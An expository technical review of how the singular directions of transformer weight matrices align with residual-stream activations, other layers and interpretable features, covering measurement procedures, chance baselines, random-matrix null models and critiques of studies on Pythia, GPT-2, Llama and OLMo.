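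The result for the rotation-equivariant nonlinearity, which divides the vector Wh by its length, is harder to interpret. Jeong and colleagues take its low score as evidence that a nonlinearity must break rotational symmetry to keep the layers aligned. But in this network the gradients themselves agreed poorly, and the weights retained nearly all of the agreement they had. Their symmetry argument also implies that any nonlinear layer, including this one, prevents independent rotations. The control therefore shows that the choice of nonlinearity matters, but not that drift explains the difference.

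Shared directions do not depend on Adam, since agreement in the ReLU network reached 0.933 with SGD and momentum. Agreement in the linear network was only 0.075, but the starting weights still dominated its leading directions, so this run does not test whether SGD avoids drift. Large starting weights can also hide learned structure in an accurate network. With a version of Adam that behaved almost like SGD and made small updates, the ReLU network reached 96.8 per cent accuracy while agreement stayed at chance. Shrinking the starting weights raised agreement to 0.958 but lowered accuracy to 88.5 per cent.

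Jeong and colleagues also tested the effect of nonlinearities in a transformer with 34 million parameters. Removing the activation function from the MLP's gate lowered agreement between the gate matrices' input directions from 0.66 to 0.37, while perplexity rose by only 3 per cent. Value matrices normally have no nonlinearity acting directly on their outputs, and in Llama-3.1-8B their leading directions agree least. Adding a nonlinearity there in the small transformer raised agreement between the value matrices' output directions from 0.04 to 0.47 and between their input directions from 0.20 to 0.33, with almost no change in perplexity.

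The explanation for query and key matrices is weaker. Jeong and colleagues credit the softmax, but rotating a head's queries and keys together does not change the scores passed to the softmax, so the softmax cannot fix the frame inside a head as an elementwise activation does. Rotary encoding restricts that frame for queries and keys but not for values, which fits the low agreement of value matrices in Llama. But GPT-2 XL shows the same ordering without rotary encoding, so rotary encoding cannot be the full explanation.

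### Pretraining and preference training

Ruscio and Thompson compared seven base models with 14 versions fine-tuned with instruction or preference training. They measured, relative to chance, what share of each weight change lay in the 50 leading activation directions and what share lay in the 50 directions that the unembedding amplifies most.

| Matrices | Activation directions | Unembedding directions |
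|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| Value and MLP input | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| Attention output and MLP output | 1.28 | 1.10 |

Query and key updates favour the activation directions in all 14 comparisons, with ratios from 1.22 to 3.14. The concentration is modest in absolute terms, since at a width of 4,096 a ratio of 2 means that the 50 directions hold 2.4 per cent of the update's squared size.

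A large change from instruction training can hide the effect of the preference training that follows it. In OLMo-2-7B, the query–key ratio was 1.70 for the whole change from the base model but 2.67 for the preference step alone. In Tulu-3-8B, the two ratios were almost equal, at 2.18 and 2.08.

The pattern also appears outside preference training. Pythia-410M had a query–key ratio of 3.30 during the last 15,000 steps of ordinary pretraining, and all three objectives in the brief fine-tuning runs concentrated query and key updates. Ordinary text gave the highest ratio, but Ruscio and Thompson had used the dataset from that run to find the leading activation directions. The preference runs were also too short to teach the preferences reliably, so the comparison doesn't establish which objective produces the pattern most strongly.

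The updates to writing matrices favour some directions over others, despite their low ratios. In OLMo-2-1B, 50 of the 2,048 directions held 41 to 59 per cent of the variance of the error signals reaching these matrices. Most of this structure lies outside the leading unembedding directions, which the 50 directions overlapped by only 0.026 to 0.036, compared with 0.024 expected by chance.

Earlier in pretraining, the errors point towards the unembedding's leading directions. In Pythia-410M, their overlap with these directions peaked around step 1,000 at 0.242, about five times chance. The ratio for the writing matrices peaked at the same time, at 2.52, and fell to 1.30 by the end. Later training can still favour these directions. E5-Mistral-7B, a model fine-tuned to compare texts, had a ratio of 1.71 for its writing matrices.

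Fine-tuning also works when it cannot change the usual matrices. With LoRA adapters on only the query and key matrices, Ruscio and Thompson obtained about 83 per cent of the improvement in loss from adapters on all matrices. Adapters on only the writing matrices gave almost the full improvement, and their updates remained close to chance in the unembedding directions, with ratios of 1.14 to 1.15.

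## Measuring alignment between singular directions and the residual stream across model sizes

In trained transformers, the directions a weight matrix amplifies most, and some of those it amplifies least, tend to match directions in which its input activations vary. Researchers have found this in models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters, but nobody seems to have measured under controlled conditions whether the match gets stronger as models grow. Existing scores are hard to compare because random directions look more alike in a narrow model than in a wide one.

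### The procedure

These steps measure how closely the singular directions of a matrix match a set of reference directions.

1. Fold in the normalization gains G, so that a reading matrix W becomes WG. If the model uses LayerNorm, include the mean-subtracting matrix C as well, which gives WGC for a reading matrix and CW for a writing matrix.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of the result, UΣVᵀ.
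3. Take the side that touches the residual stream. For a reading matrix, this is the input side, V. For a writing matrix, it is the output side, U.
4. Choose the reference directions. They can be the coordinate axes, the eigenvectors of the activation covariance, or the singular directions of another layer.
5. Compute the overlap. For a singular direction v and a reference direction b, it is |v·b|. For k singular directions V_k and k perpendicular reference directions B_k, it is ‖V_kᵀB_k‖²/k, the sum of all k² squared cosines divided by k. This is 1 if both sets span the same subspace and 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular.
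6. Divide by the overlap that random directions would have.

Skipping the first step, folding the normalization gains G into W, can change the answer completely. If W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, it amplifies all directions equally. But with gains of 3 and 1, the layer responds three times as strongly to the first coordinate as to the second, so the leading singular direction of WG lies along the first axis. Each layer has its own gains, so comparisons between layers need folded matrices. Activations used as a reference for WG must be taken after the normalization but before the gains are applied.

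In a square matrix, the left singular vectors (U) and right singular vectors (V) both have d entries, so their size can't be used to tell which set belongs to the residual stream. Some software also stores matrices transposed, which swaps U and V.

Claims about what an attention head does require decomposing the product W_QᵀW_K, not W_Q alone. The product's output singular vectors are residual stream directions for the attending token, and its input singular vectors are residual stream directions for the attended token. With rotary encoding, the product also depends on the distance between the tokens.

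### Chance levels at different widths

The cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector. It is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d, so its average absolute value is about √(2/(πd)). Its average square is 1/d, so adding k² such squares and dividing by k gives a chance level of k/d for the overlap between two k-dimensional subspaces.

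| Score for random directions | d = 768 | d = 1,024 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute cosine | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| Largest absolute cosine with any of d perpendicular directions | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Subspace overlap, k = 64 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.016 |

A subspace overlap of 0.083 therefore equals the chance level at a width of 768 but is more than five times the chance level at 4,096. The second row matters when searching for the best match among many reference directions, because the search itself raises the score.

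Dividing by chance does not make models of different widths fully comparable. Perfect overlap with k = 64 gives a ratio of 12 at a width of 768 and 64 at a width of 4,096. A second score avoids this problem:

(overlap − k/d) / (1 − k/d)

The chance-corrected overlap between two subspaces is 0 on average if they are random and 1 if they are identical, whatever the model's width. The number of directions in each subspace, k, still matters, because 64 directions make up 8.3 per cent of a 768-dimensional space but 1.6 per cent of a 4,096-dimensional one.

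Scores that weight directions by their singular values or variances need a different control, one that randomizes the directions but keeps the weighting. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, used such a control to test whether an inner product built from the unembedding matrix helps transfer concept directions from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, their alignment score was indistinguishable from what the spectrum alone would produce (p = 0.95).

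### Signs and near-equal singular values

The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both the left and right singular vectors, u and v, leaves the matrix unchanged. If singular directions from two layers have cosines of 0.9 and −0.9 with the same reference direction, they are equally well aligned with it, but their average cosine is 0. Averaging the absolute values or squares of the cosines avoids this error.

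Singular directions are unstable when their singular values are nearly equal. The matrix with rows (3, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) has its leading direction only 0.3 degrees from the first axis. If the last entry is 2.99 instead of 1, the same small off-diagonal entries turn the leading direction by 32 degrees. Slight noise can thus mix two singular directions almost completely, although the plane they span stays the same. In a 4,096 × 4,096 Gaussian matrix with the usual starting scale, the average gap between neighbouring singular values is only 0.0006. Individual directions are meaningful only where a singular value is well separated from the others. Elsewhere, it is safer to compare subspaces, ideally with the dimension k chosen so that the cutoff falls at a visible gap between singular values.

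Eigenvectors have the same weakness. *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method* (2026) reports that the leading eigenvectors of successive layers point in quite different directions in BERT-base, GPT2-medium and GPTNeo-2.7B. It also reports that the gap between the two largest eigenvalues is usually very small, so the leading eigenvectors could differ even if the layers shared a larger subspace.

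### Alignment with the coordinate axes

The participation ratio tests whether a singular direction lies near a few coordinate axes:

PR = 1 / Σvᵢ⁴

The participation ratio of a unit vector is one divided by the sum of the fourth powers of its coordinates. It is 1 if only one coordinate is nonzero and d if all d coordinates have the same magnitude. A random direction scores about d/3, because its coordinates are approximately Gaussian with variance 1/d and so have an average fourth power of about 3/d². That is about 257 at a width of 768 and 1,366 at a width of 4,096.

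The participation ratio is very sensitive to one large coordinate. Suppose a direction has a value of 0.3 on one axis and is otherwise random. That axis holds only 9 per cent of the squared length, but at a width of 4,096 the ratio falls from 1,366 to about 115. At a width of 768, it falls from 257 to about 88. The same component therefore reduces the ratio to 8 per cent of its random value in the wide model and 34 per cent in the narrow one.

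Some papers use "participation ratio" for other quantities. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), it is ‖v‖₂/‖v‖₄, where ‖v‖₄ is the fourth root of Σvᵢ⁴. For a unit vector, this is the fourth root of the ratio defined above, so a random direction at a width of 4,096 scores about 6.1 instead of 1,366. Fernando and Guitchounts compute a participation ratio from singular values, which measures how many of them are large and does not depend on the axes.

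### Random matrices as a null model

Random matrix theory describes the singular values and directions of a matrix whose entries are independent noise. Let the matrix have n rows or columns on its longer side and m on its shorter side, and let σ be the standard deviation of its entries. For large matrices, the Marchenko–Pastur law places all the singular values between

σ√n (1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n (1 + √(m/n))

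With σ = 0.02, a 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix has singular values from 0 to 2.56. A 1,024 × 4,096 key matrix, the shape in Llama-3.1-8B, has singular values from 0.64 to 1.92. Values outside these ranges suggest learned structure. A square matrix can only have values above its range, because its lower limit is 0.

A common model of a trained matrix is learned structure plus noise. For a square matrix whose noise has singular values between 0 and 2s, standard theory predicts that a single learned component of strength θ can't be distinguished from the noise by its singular value if θ is below s. If θ is above s, the predicted singular value is θ + s²/θ, and the predicted cosine between the measured direction and the true one is √(1 − s²/θ²). The last column below gives the cosine there would be between the measured directions of two layers that had learned exactly the same direction with independent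 noise.

| Strength θ | Singular value | Cosine with true direction | Cosine between two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s or less | about 2s | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1.5s | 2.17s | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 2s | 2.50s | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 3s | 3.33s | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Noise can make measured alignment lower than real alignment, especially for weak components. It also inflates the large singular values. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) shrank the large values to correct for this and removed the small ones, which improved generalization in networks trained with some wrong labels.

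The theory also predicts that the singular directions are random, so their entries should look Gaussian. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) tests this in image classifiers with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares an observed distribution with a predicted one. Most directions passed, but many of those with the largest singular values failed. Those directions also had higher inverse participation ratios, Σvᵢ⁴, than random vectors. The spacings between neighbouring singular values still matched the random prediction after training.

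In the residual stream, this test can only detect alignment with the axes. A learned direction with an arbitrary orientation also has Gaussian entries, so the test can't distinguish it from a random one. This was much less of a problem for the image classifiers because their architecture gives the hidden neurons special axes. For the residual stream, comparing the singular directions with the activations is more informative.

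### Comparing weights with activation covariance

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, made this comparison in BERT-base, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. Using text from WikiText or BookCorpus, they calculated the mean-centered covariance of each matrix's inputs. They then found the largest cosine between each input singular direction and any eigenvector of that covariance. Their printed formula omits the absolute value, which is needed to repeat the measurement correctly.

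In the tenth block of BERT, directions of the MLP input matrix with unusually large or small singular values had overlaps above 0.5, compared with about 0.12 expected by chance for a maximum over 768 eigenvectors. The overlap was much lower for directions with singular values within the random range. The table shows where overlap was high in the tenth block of the other two models.

| Matrix | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B |
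|---|---|---|
| Query | Largest values | Largest values |
| Key and value | Largest values | Both ends |
| MLP input | Both ends | Both ends |
| Attention output | Neither end | Neither end |
| MLP output | Both ends | Little overlap |

Other blocks had similar patterns, with some exceptions. In block 15 of Pythia, for example, the largest singular directions of the attention output matrix did overlap with the covariance.

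Only the first three rows describe alignment with the residual stream. The other two matrices write to the stream, so testing their alignment with it would require comparing their output directions with the stream's covariance.

Attention output matrices may write strongly to one learned direction even if, as Staats and colleagues conclude, they stay close to their random starting state. Jeong and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.89 in the same Llama model. If neighbouring layers shared one output direction and had independent noise, that cosine would require a leading singular value of about 3.3s, well above the noise limit of 2s. A single such value among 4,096 would be easy to miss in a histogram.

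The noise limits are approximate. Staats and colleagues calculated σ from all the entries of each trained matrix, partly because some Llama matrices had been strongly regularized. Learned components also add to the variance of these entries, which widens the limits and can hide weak outliers.

### Means and outliers in the covariance

The leading eigenvectors of a covariance matrix can reflect only a few unusual features of the activations. One such feature is a large mean, if it isn't subtracted. If activations have variance 1 in every direction around a mean vector of length 10, the matrix of average products has eigenvalue 101 along the mean and 1 in every other direction. A high overlap with its leading eigenvector would show that the weights respond to a constant vector, not to differences between tokens. Staats and colleagues avoided this by subtracting the mean. It is still useful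 to compare the weights with the mean direction separately, since they can align with it too.

Outlier coordinates can dominate even a centred covariance. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 50 and the other 4,095 have standard deviations of 1. The first coordinate accounts for 38 per cent of the total variance, and the leading eigenvector lies almost exactly on its axis. A matrix with a large column for that coordinate would then seem to align with the data, but only because the coordinate is an outlier. Repeating the measurement with that coordinate removed from both the weights and the activations would reveal this.

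A massive activation at a single token can have the same effect. RMSNorm reduces the problem because no normalized coordinate can exceed √d. At a width of 4,096, the limit is 64, so an extreme value at one token in 512 adds at most 8 to the variance. Wang et al. (2025) found in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* that the leading input singular direction of a matrix approximating the relevant modules triggers very large token norms. In such cases the alignment is real but may involve only a few tokens.

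Staats and colleagues do not report controlling for outlier coordinates, but a few outliers could not explain high overlap across whole regions of the spectrum. The squared cosines between one eigenvector and all the singular directions sum to 1, so an eigenvector can have an overlap above 0.5 with at most three of them.

### Removing small singular values

High overlap does not prove that a model uses a direction. Staats and colleagues therefore ranked the singular values of each matrix by size, split them into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in all matrices of a given type, and measured the effect on Pythia's perplexity. Removing the group with the largest values raised perplexity the most. For query, key and value matrices, removing groups with smaller values generally raised it less.

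In the MLP matrices, by contrast, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values hurt more than removing groups from the middle, even though it changed the weights less. This is possibly because a direction's contribution to the output depends on both its singular value and the size of the activations along it. A singular value of 0.5 and activations with a standard deviation of 10 produce an output of typical size 5, while a singular value of 1.5 and activations with a standard deviation of 1 produce only 1.5. Training could therefore lower the singular value of a direction with very large activations while the direction remains important.

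These matrices are not square, so even their smallest singular values start well above 0, and training can lower them. Setting such a value to zero removes the direction, which shows that the model needs the remaining signal but not that it needs the signal to be weak. Raising the smallest values to the typical size would directly test whether the signal needs to be weak.

Staats and colleagues also removed groups of singular values from BERT before or after fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning had little effect on final accuracy, but removing it afterwards reduced accuracy sharply. According to the abstract of the final version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential group after fine-tuning.

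The inference that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning relies on comparing their removal before and after fine-tuning. This comparison is not clean, because a model that loses them first can use fine-tuning to repair the damage. The Pythia result also shows that small singular values can matter in a model without any fine-tuning.

### Overlap between layers

The third type of reference is another layer. Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether each transformer block writes to the directions that the next block reads. They computed each block's Jacobian, the matrix that maps a small change in the block's input to the resulting change in its output, and averaged it over 1,000 text samples. They then compared the 64 leading output directions of each block with the 64 leading input directions of the next.

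The skip path complicates this measurement because it adds the identity to the Jacobian, so J = I + R, where R comes from the attention and MLP layers. If R is small, JᵀJ and JJᵀ are both approximately I + R + Rᵀ. Since JᵀJ determines a block's input directions and JJᵀ its output directions, the two sets almost coincide. Even in an untrained OLMo 3 7B, the overlap between a block's input and output directions was 0.95 in the middle layers, about 60 times chance. Training lowered it to 0.65.

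The table gives the average overlap between adjacent blocks, with and without the identity.

| Model | J | R | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| OLMo 3 7B, end of pretraining | 0.032 | 0.060 | 0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.016 | slightly raised in late layers | 0.025 |

Llama's overlap of 0.019 without the identity is only 1.2 times the 0.016 expected by chance. The overlap between two random subspaces of this size would rarely differ from 0.016 by more than 0.001, so the excess is probably real, but it is tiny. The squared cosines sum to 64 times the overlap, which is 1.2 for Llama and 1.0 by chance. A single shared direction would have raised the sum to about 2.

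OLMo's overlap is 3.8 times chance, equivalent to about three shared directions out of 64. In layers 6 to 14, it reaches 0.09 to 0.15. Gemma's score for the full Jacobian is below chance, which suggests that its blocks tend to write outside the directions that the next block's Jacobian amplifies most.

These results are compatible with the strong agreement between layers that Jeong and colleagues found in Llama. Jeong and colleagues compared the layers' input directions with each other and their output directions with each other. Neighbouring layers can share an input direction and share an output direction even if one layer's output direction does not align with the next layer's input direction. Fernando and Guitchounts also calculated each Jacobian for a token with no context. Such a token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1. The query and key matrices therefore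 have no effect on the Jacobian, and the strong agreement between query matrices could not appear in their measurement.

*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) also studies Jacobians without the identity, but expresses one layer's Jacobian in the singular directions of another. If the result is nearly diagonal, the layers share both their input and output directions. Fernando and Guitchounts report that this study covered more than 30 models and that stronger coupling correlated with better benchmark performance (R² = 0.80).

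In other networks, the weight matrices of consecutive layers also tend to be weakly aligned. *Rank Minimization, Alignment and Weight Decay in Neural Networks* finds this in image, speech and language models, and reports that weight decay strengthens the alignment. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes similar experiments in which the leading directions align slightly soon after training begins, and the alignment then becomes more diffuse. The transformer in that work also had regular bands of alignment between query and key matrices, which interact inside the attention heads rather than in the residual stream.

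### Results by checkpoint and model size

The clearest comparisons are between checkpoints of the same model, because width and architecture stay fixed. At the start of training, Staats and colleagues found no overlap between weights and activation covariance in the tenth block of Pythia-410M. After 1,000 steps, the largest singular directions of every matrix type overlapped with the covariance. This overlap later grew in the query, key and value matrices and declined in the attention output matrix. The smallest singular directions of the MLP matrices gained most of their overlap late in training.

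In OLMo 3 7B, the overlap between adjacent blocks without the identity rose from chance to 3.8 times chance during pretraining. After 471,000 of about 1.4 million steps, it had begun to rise in the middle layers. Both kinds of alignment therefore result from training, but they develop at different times and in different parts of the network.

There seems to be no controlled study of how either kind of alignment changes with model size. The three models that Staats and colleagues studied range from 110 million to 8 billion parameters, but they also differ in architecture, training data and training objective. Similar patterns appear in all three, so overlap with the covariance does not require a large model, but this comparison does not establish whether the overlap grows with size.

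Comparisons between model families are unreliable even at similar sizes. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B have the same width and number of layers, but their overlaps between adjacent blocks are 1.2 and 3.8 times chance. A difference this large could easily hide an effect of scale or be mistaken for one. The correlation between coupling and benchmark performance is also confounded, because better models may be larger, trained on more data, or both.

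Some studies compare Pythia models of different sizes, but they measure singular values rather than singular directions. They associate a low effective rank of the unembedding matrix with worse performance. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) questions this link.

Pythia would also suit a study of directions because EleutherAI trained its models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same data in the same order. Their widths range from 512 to 5,120. For k = 64, the alignment expected by chance falls from 0.125 in the narrowest model to 0.0125 in the widest, so a score not corrected for chance could make alignment appear to weaken with size when only the width had changed. The larger Pythia models also used lower learning rates, so the comparison would not completely isolate the effect of size.

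## What the singular directions represent

Some singular directions of a trained weight matrix correspond to things the model uses, such as a group of related words or a feature that an attention head responds to. Most of the evidence comes from attention heads in small models and does not cover every singular direction. Models also depend on their outlier coordinates, but it is much less clear that these represent anything about the text.

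### Directions as lists of words

In 2022, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, tested whether people can recognize a meaning in singular directions. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. For each attention head, they multiplied the output and value matrices to get W_OW_V, which turns an attended token's vector into what the head writes. They then followed these steps:

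1. Decompose the product, or one of the MLP matrices, into singular directions.
2. Take a direction on the side that faces the residual stream.
3. Multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. List the tokens with the highest scores.

In one head in layer 22, one direction gave words about writing, another words about recordings, and a third words about social media. The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, so the researchers also listed the tokens at the opposite end, which sometimes formed their own group. In another head, fire and ice were at opposite ends of one direction. The first direction of a head was often just a list of very common tokens. Random Gaussian matrices produced no coherent groups.

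The researchers counted the interpretable directions by reading the token lists for the first 40 directions of every MLP input matrix, 960 in total. They accepted a direction if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its tokens fitted one concept, and they accepted a larger share in deeper layers. The manual review took about six hours, so they then had GPT-3 propose a theme for each list and used a second prompt to check it. Across three sizes of GPT-2, about 70 to 80 per cent of the first 30 MLP directions passed this check.

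That figure is probably too high. The researchers acknowledged that GPT-3 tended to find themes where there were none, and unlike the human labelers, it did not mark the first direction as meaningless. The method also works best on late layers, because an early layer may use directions that later layers rely on but that do not yet correspond to output words. It had little success with the query–key products W_QᵀW_K, where more recent work has found a different kind of evidence.

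### A toy model with known features

Nobody knows a language model's true features in advance, so *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* begins with a toy model whose features can be observed. The model has 20 features and a width of 10. Each token's vector is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by a random strength. The model learns the feature vectors while it is trained to recover the strengths from the token's vector. Its attention head is also trained to attend to a token when certain features are present, for example when the attending token has feature 0 and the attended token has feature 1.

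Without the attention head, the features form ten pairs of opposite vectors, spread evenly through the space. With the head, the query–key product M = W_QᵀW_K develops a single large singular value. The corresponding output direction matches feature 0, the input direction matches feature 1, and both features become perpendicular to all the others.

A larger version had 100 features and a width of 50. Its head had 20 pairs of features to detect, with target scores from 26 down to 7. All 40 features aligned with singular directions, and the singular values followed the target scores.

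Alignment develops one pair at a time, starting with the strongest. In a run with four pairs, the first singular direction aligned with its feature after about 1,500 steps, while the feature barely moved. The second direction kept shifting until about step 4,000, when the second feature abruptly turned perpendicular to the first feature. Alignment also occurred with rotary position encoding, where the model used the slowly rotating planes for features whose position did not matter.

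### When alignment provably occurs

The paper's first theorem covers a head that looks for one pair of features, x₁ in the attending token and y₁ in the attended token. Let X be the matrix whose columns are all the features that attending tokens can have, let Y be the same for attended tokens, and let S_X = XXᵀ and S_Y = YYᵀ. The best query–key product is then

M = α(S_X⁻¹x₁)(S_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

where α is a positive constant. M has one nonzero singular value, and its singular directions are S_X⁻¹x₁ and S_Y⁻¹y₁, rescaled to length 1.

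The inverse matrices turn these directions away from competing features. Suppose attending tokens have only two possible features, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The singular direction is then (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to x₂, so the head responds to x₁ but not to x₂. But this direction is 37 degrees away from x₁. If the features are instead spread evenly in all directions, S_X is a multiple of the identity matrix and the singular direction matches x₁.

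The proof partly assumes its conclusion, because the target attention already contains the alignment. With more features than dimensions, no M gives the ideal score for every combination of features, so the researchers define the target attention with the formula above and prove that training recovers that matrix and no other. The formula is a reasonable choice because it is the least-squares fit to the ideal scores.

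A second theorem covers features that are spread almost evenly. If e measures how far S_X and S_Y are from multiples of the identity, the angle θ between a feature and its singular direction satisfies

sin θ < τ/(1 − τ), with τ = 4e² + 4e

provided that τ is below 1. The right-hand side is below 1 only if e is less than about 0.11, so for larger values the theorem does not restrict the angle. Using sparse autoencoder features as a stand-in for GPT-2's true features, the researchers estimated e at between 10 and 55. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about GPT-2.

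They also tested uneven features directly, by stretching the toy model's features along a random direction until e reached 50. The average cosine between a feature and its best-matching singular direction stayed above 0.75. For comparison, a random vector in ten dimensions has a cosine of about 0.6 with the closest of ten perpendicular directions. Multiplying the singular directions by S_X, which undoes the inverse, improved the match but requires knowing how the features are distributed.

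According to the third theorem, two features are perpendicular in the best solution if overlap between them adds to the loss and they can become perpendicular without making attention less accurate.

### Tests in Pythia and GPT-2

Alignment has a consequence that researchers can test without knowing the features. The score for an attending token r and an attended token s is a sum with one term for each singular direction:

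rᵀMs = Σₖ σₖ(r·uₖ)(vₖ·s)

If features lie along singular directions and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should account for most of the score. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the researchers first subtracted the average score of the other tokens.

They examined heads that take part in indirect object identification, where the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To measure how evenly the terms contribute, they divided the square of the terms' average absolute value by the average of their squares. With 64 terms, this ratio is 1 if all have the same size, about 0.64 if they are Gaussian, and 1/64 if only one is nonzero.

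In Pythia-160M, the measure fell during training, meaning that the scores came to depend on fewer terms, although some heads showed this only weakly. The fall disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular directions but kept the singular values, so a few large singular values cannot explain it. The largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values, so studying only a head's leading directions could miss other directions the head uses.

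The rotation control changes the matrix, so the rotated head no longer gives the same scores. A stricter control would leave the matrix unchanged and split the same scores along other axes, such as the 64 coordinates of the head's queries and keys.

The researchers also counted the terms needed to reach the total score. In Pythia, one to four terms were typically enough, and the counts were also low for most heads in GPT-2 across 128 prompts. This is weaker evidence, because positive and negative terms cancel. For example, the sum of 64 independent Gaussian terms with mean 0 is typically about eight times the size of a single term, and the four or five largest terms would be enough to reach it.

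### More features than directions

Singular directions are perpendicular, and a matrix cannot have more of them than its smaller dimension. A model may store many more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The autoencoders the researchers used for GPT-2 have 24,576 features per layer in a stream of width 768, while one head's query–key product has only 64 pairs of singular directions.

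One reply is that a single head needs only some of the features. The 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 model together have 9,216 pairs of singular directions. In the toy model, when a head had room for five pairs of features but had to find up to ten, the strongest pairs kept their own singular directions and the weakest shared the one with the smallest singular value. The head could not distinguish pairs that shared a direction, so it could match a feature from one pair with the partner of a feature from another.

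This reply is weaker for a whole model. In the larger toy model, 40 perpendicular features take up 40 of the 50 dimensions, so the other 60 features share the remaining ten. A language model has many heads that use different features, and a stream of width 768 can hold at most 768 perpendicular features. Some of the features that a head uses will probably overlap.

A singular direction can then lie between the vectors that make up the matrix. For example, if M = x₁y₁ᵀ + x₂y₂ᵀ, where x₁ and x₂ are the vectors from the earlier example and y₁ and y₂ are perpendicular, the leading output direction lies halfway between x₁ and x₂, about 27 degrees from each. The Conjecture researchers similarly suggested that a singular direction might represent a useful average of related features.

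### Nearly equal singular values

Even perpendicular features may not match individual singular directions if they are equally important. If x₁ and x₂ are perpendicular as well, the same M also equals

½(x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂)ᵀ + ½(x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂)ᵀ

Both versions are valid singular value decompositions, and nothing in the matrix distinguishes the one that contains the features. The toy experiments avoid this problem by giving every pair a different target score.

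A reader raised this objection to the 2022 word lists. The researchers replied that the singular values within a head fall roughly exponentially, so neighbouring values are reasonably far apart. But an exponential fall leaves much smaller gaps between the smallest values. If 64 values fell from 10 to 0.6 by the same ratio at each step, the first gap would be about 0.4 and the last less than 0.03. The same amount of noise would therefore mix the last few directions much more than the first few. If the singular values of query–key products fall in a similar way, the small ones that contribute so much in Pythia may not have stable individual directions. However, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* allows a feature to occupy a subspace spanned by several singular directions.

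### From word lists to causal use

A list of related words shows which outputs a direction would favour, but not whether the model relies on that direction. To test this, the Conjecture researchers removed single directions from a head by subtracting σuvᵀ from its matrix. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", removing the fire direction lowered that word's probability much more than removing other directions did, while removing a direction associated with ice raised it. But removing one direction from one head rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, which the researchers attributed to similar processing in other layers.

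*Beyond Components* (2025) studies singular directions in attention heads and MLPs, and reports that only a small subset contributes meaningfully to indirect object identification, even within heads that earlier work had identified as important for the task. This comes closer than a word list to showing that the model uses a direction, but a direction that contributes nothing to this task may matter for another.

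*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes a stricter test of whether singular directions are meaningful. The method takes the top three singular directions of each head's query, key, value and output matrices and treats the two signs as separate features, which would give 12,288 candidates in a model with 512 heads. An automated system scans 5 million tokens of text and writes an explanation for each candidate from the 16 examples that activate it most. Each explanation is then scored on 28 examples, 8 that activate the candidate and 20 that do not. Rejecting every example would be right 71 per cent of the time, so an accuracy of 70 per cent would not show that an explanation is good. One can also change the leading directions of separate query and key matrices without changing the attention scores, so even a good explanation of such a direction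 may describe the stored weights more than the head's function.

### Directions near the next prediction

Guda looks for directions that matter by starting from the model's output. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, the claim is that the stream is organized around the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict. The study covers 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and divides each stream vector as follows:

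1. Remove the part that lies along the predicted token's unembedding vector.
2. In what is left, find the few directions along which prompts differ most.
3. Find the directions with the next most variance.
4. Treat everything else, usually thousands of dimensions, as the remainder.

For 224 short questions, the group from step 2 had an effective size of about 4 dimensions in ten instruction-tuned models, and this size did not grow with model width. But the questions are rewordings of only 14, and a few directions are enough to distinguish those. For 96 open-ended story openings, the average effective size was 13.6 dimensions, so the choice of prompts explains at least some of the narrowness.

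Guda then scrambled each group with a fixed random rotation about 70 per cent of the way through the network, at every generated token. The averages below are for ten models, and token positions start at 0.

| Scrambled directions | Position of first changed token | Outputs with a different kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 with the most variance | 1.2 | 42.3% |
| Next 16 | 5.6 | 8.8% |
| Next 33 to 51 | 6.5 | 6.5% |
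| 12 random directions | 22.9 | 1.5% |

In one example, Llama 8B normally continued a story about a spacecraft. With the first group scrambled, it began by offering to continue the story and writing that it wanted to be sure it understood the context.

These results show that high-variance directions affect the output, but not that the predicted token's vector organizes those directions. That vector is 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation, so removing it reduces an axis's squared length by only about 0.3 to 1 per cent. Ordinary principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance alone, should therefore find nearly the same first group. The groups also differ in how far scrambling moves the vector, which could explain why the output changes later for some groups than for others. The timing may also explain the different kinds of response, since a new first word often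 commits a model to a new kind of answer.

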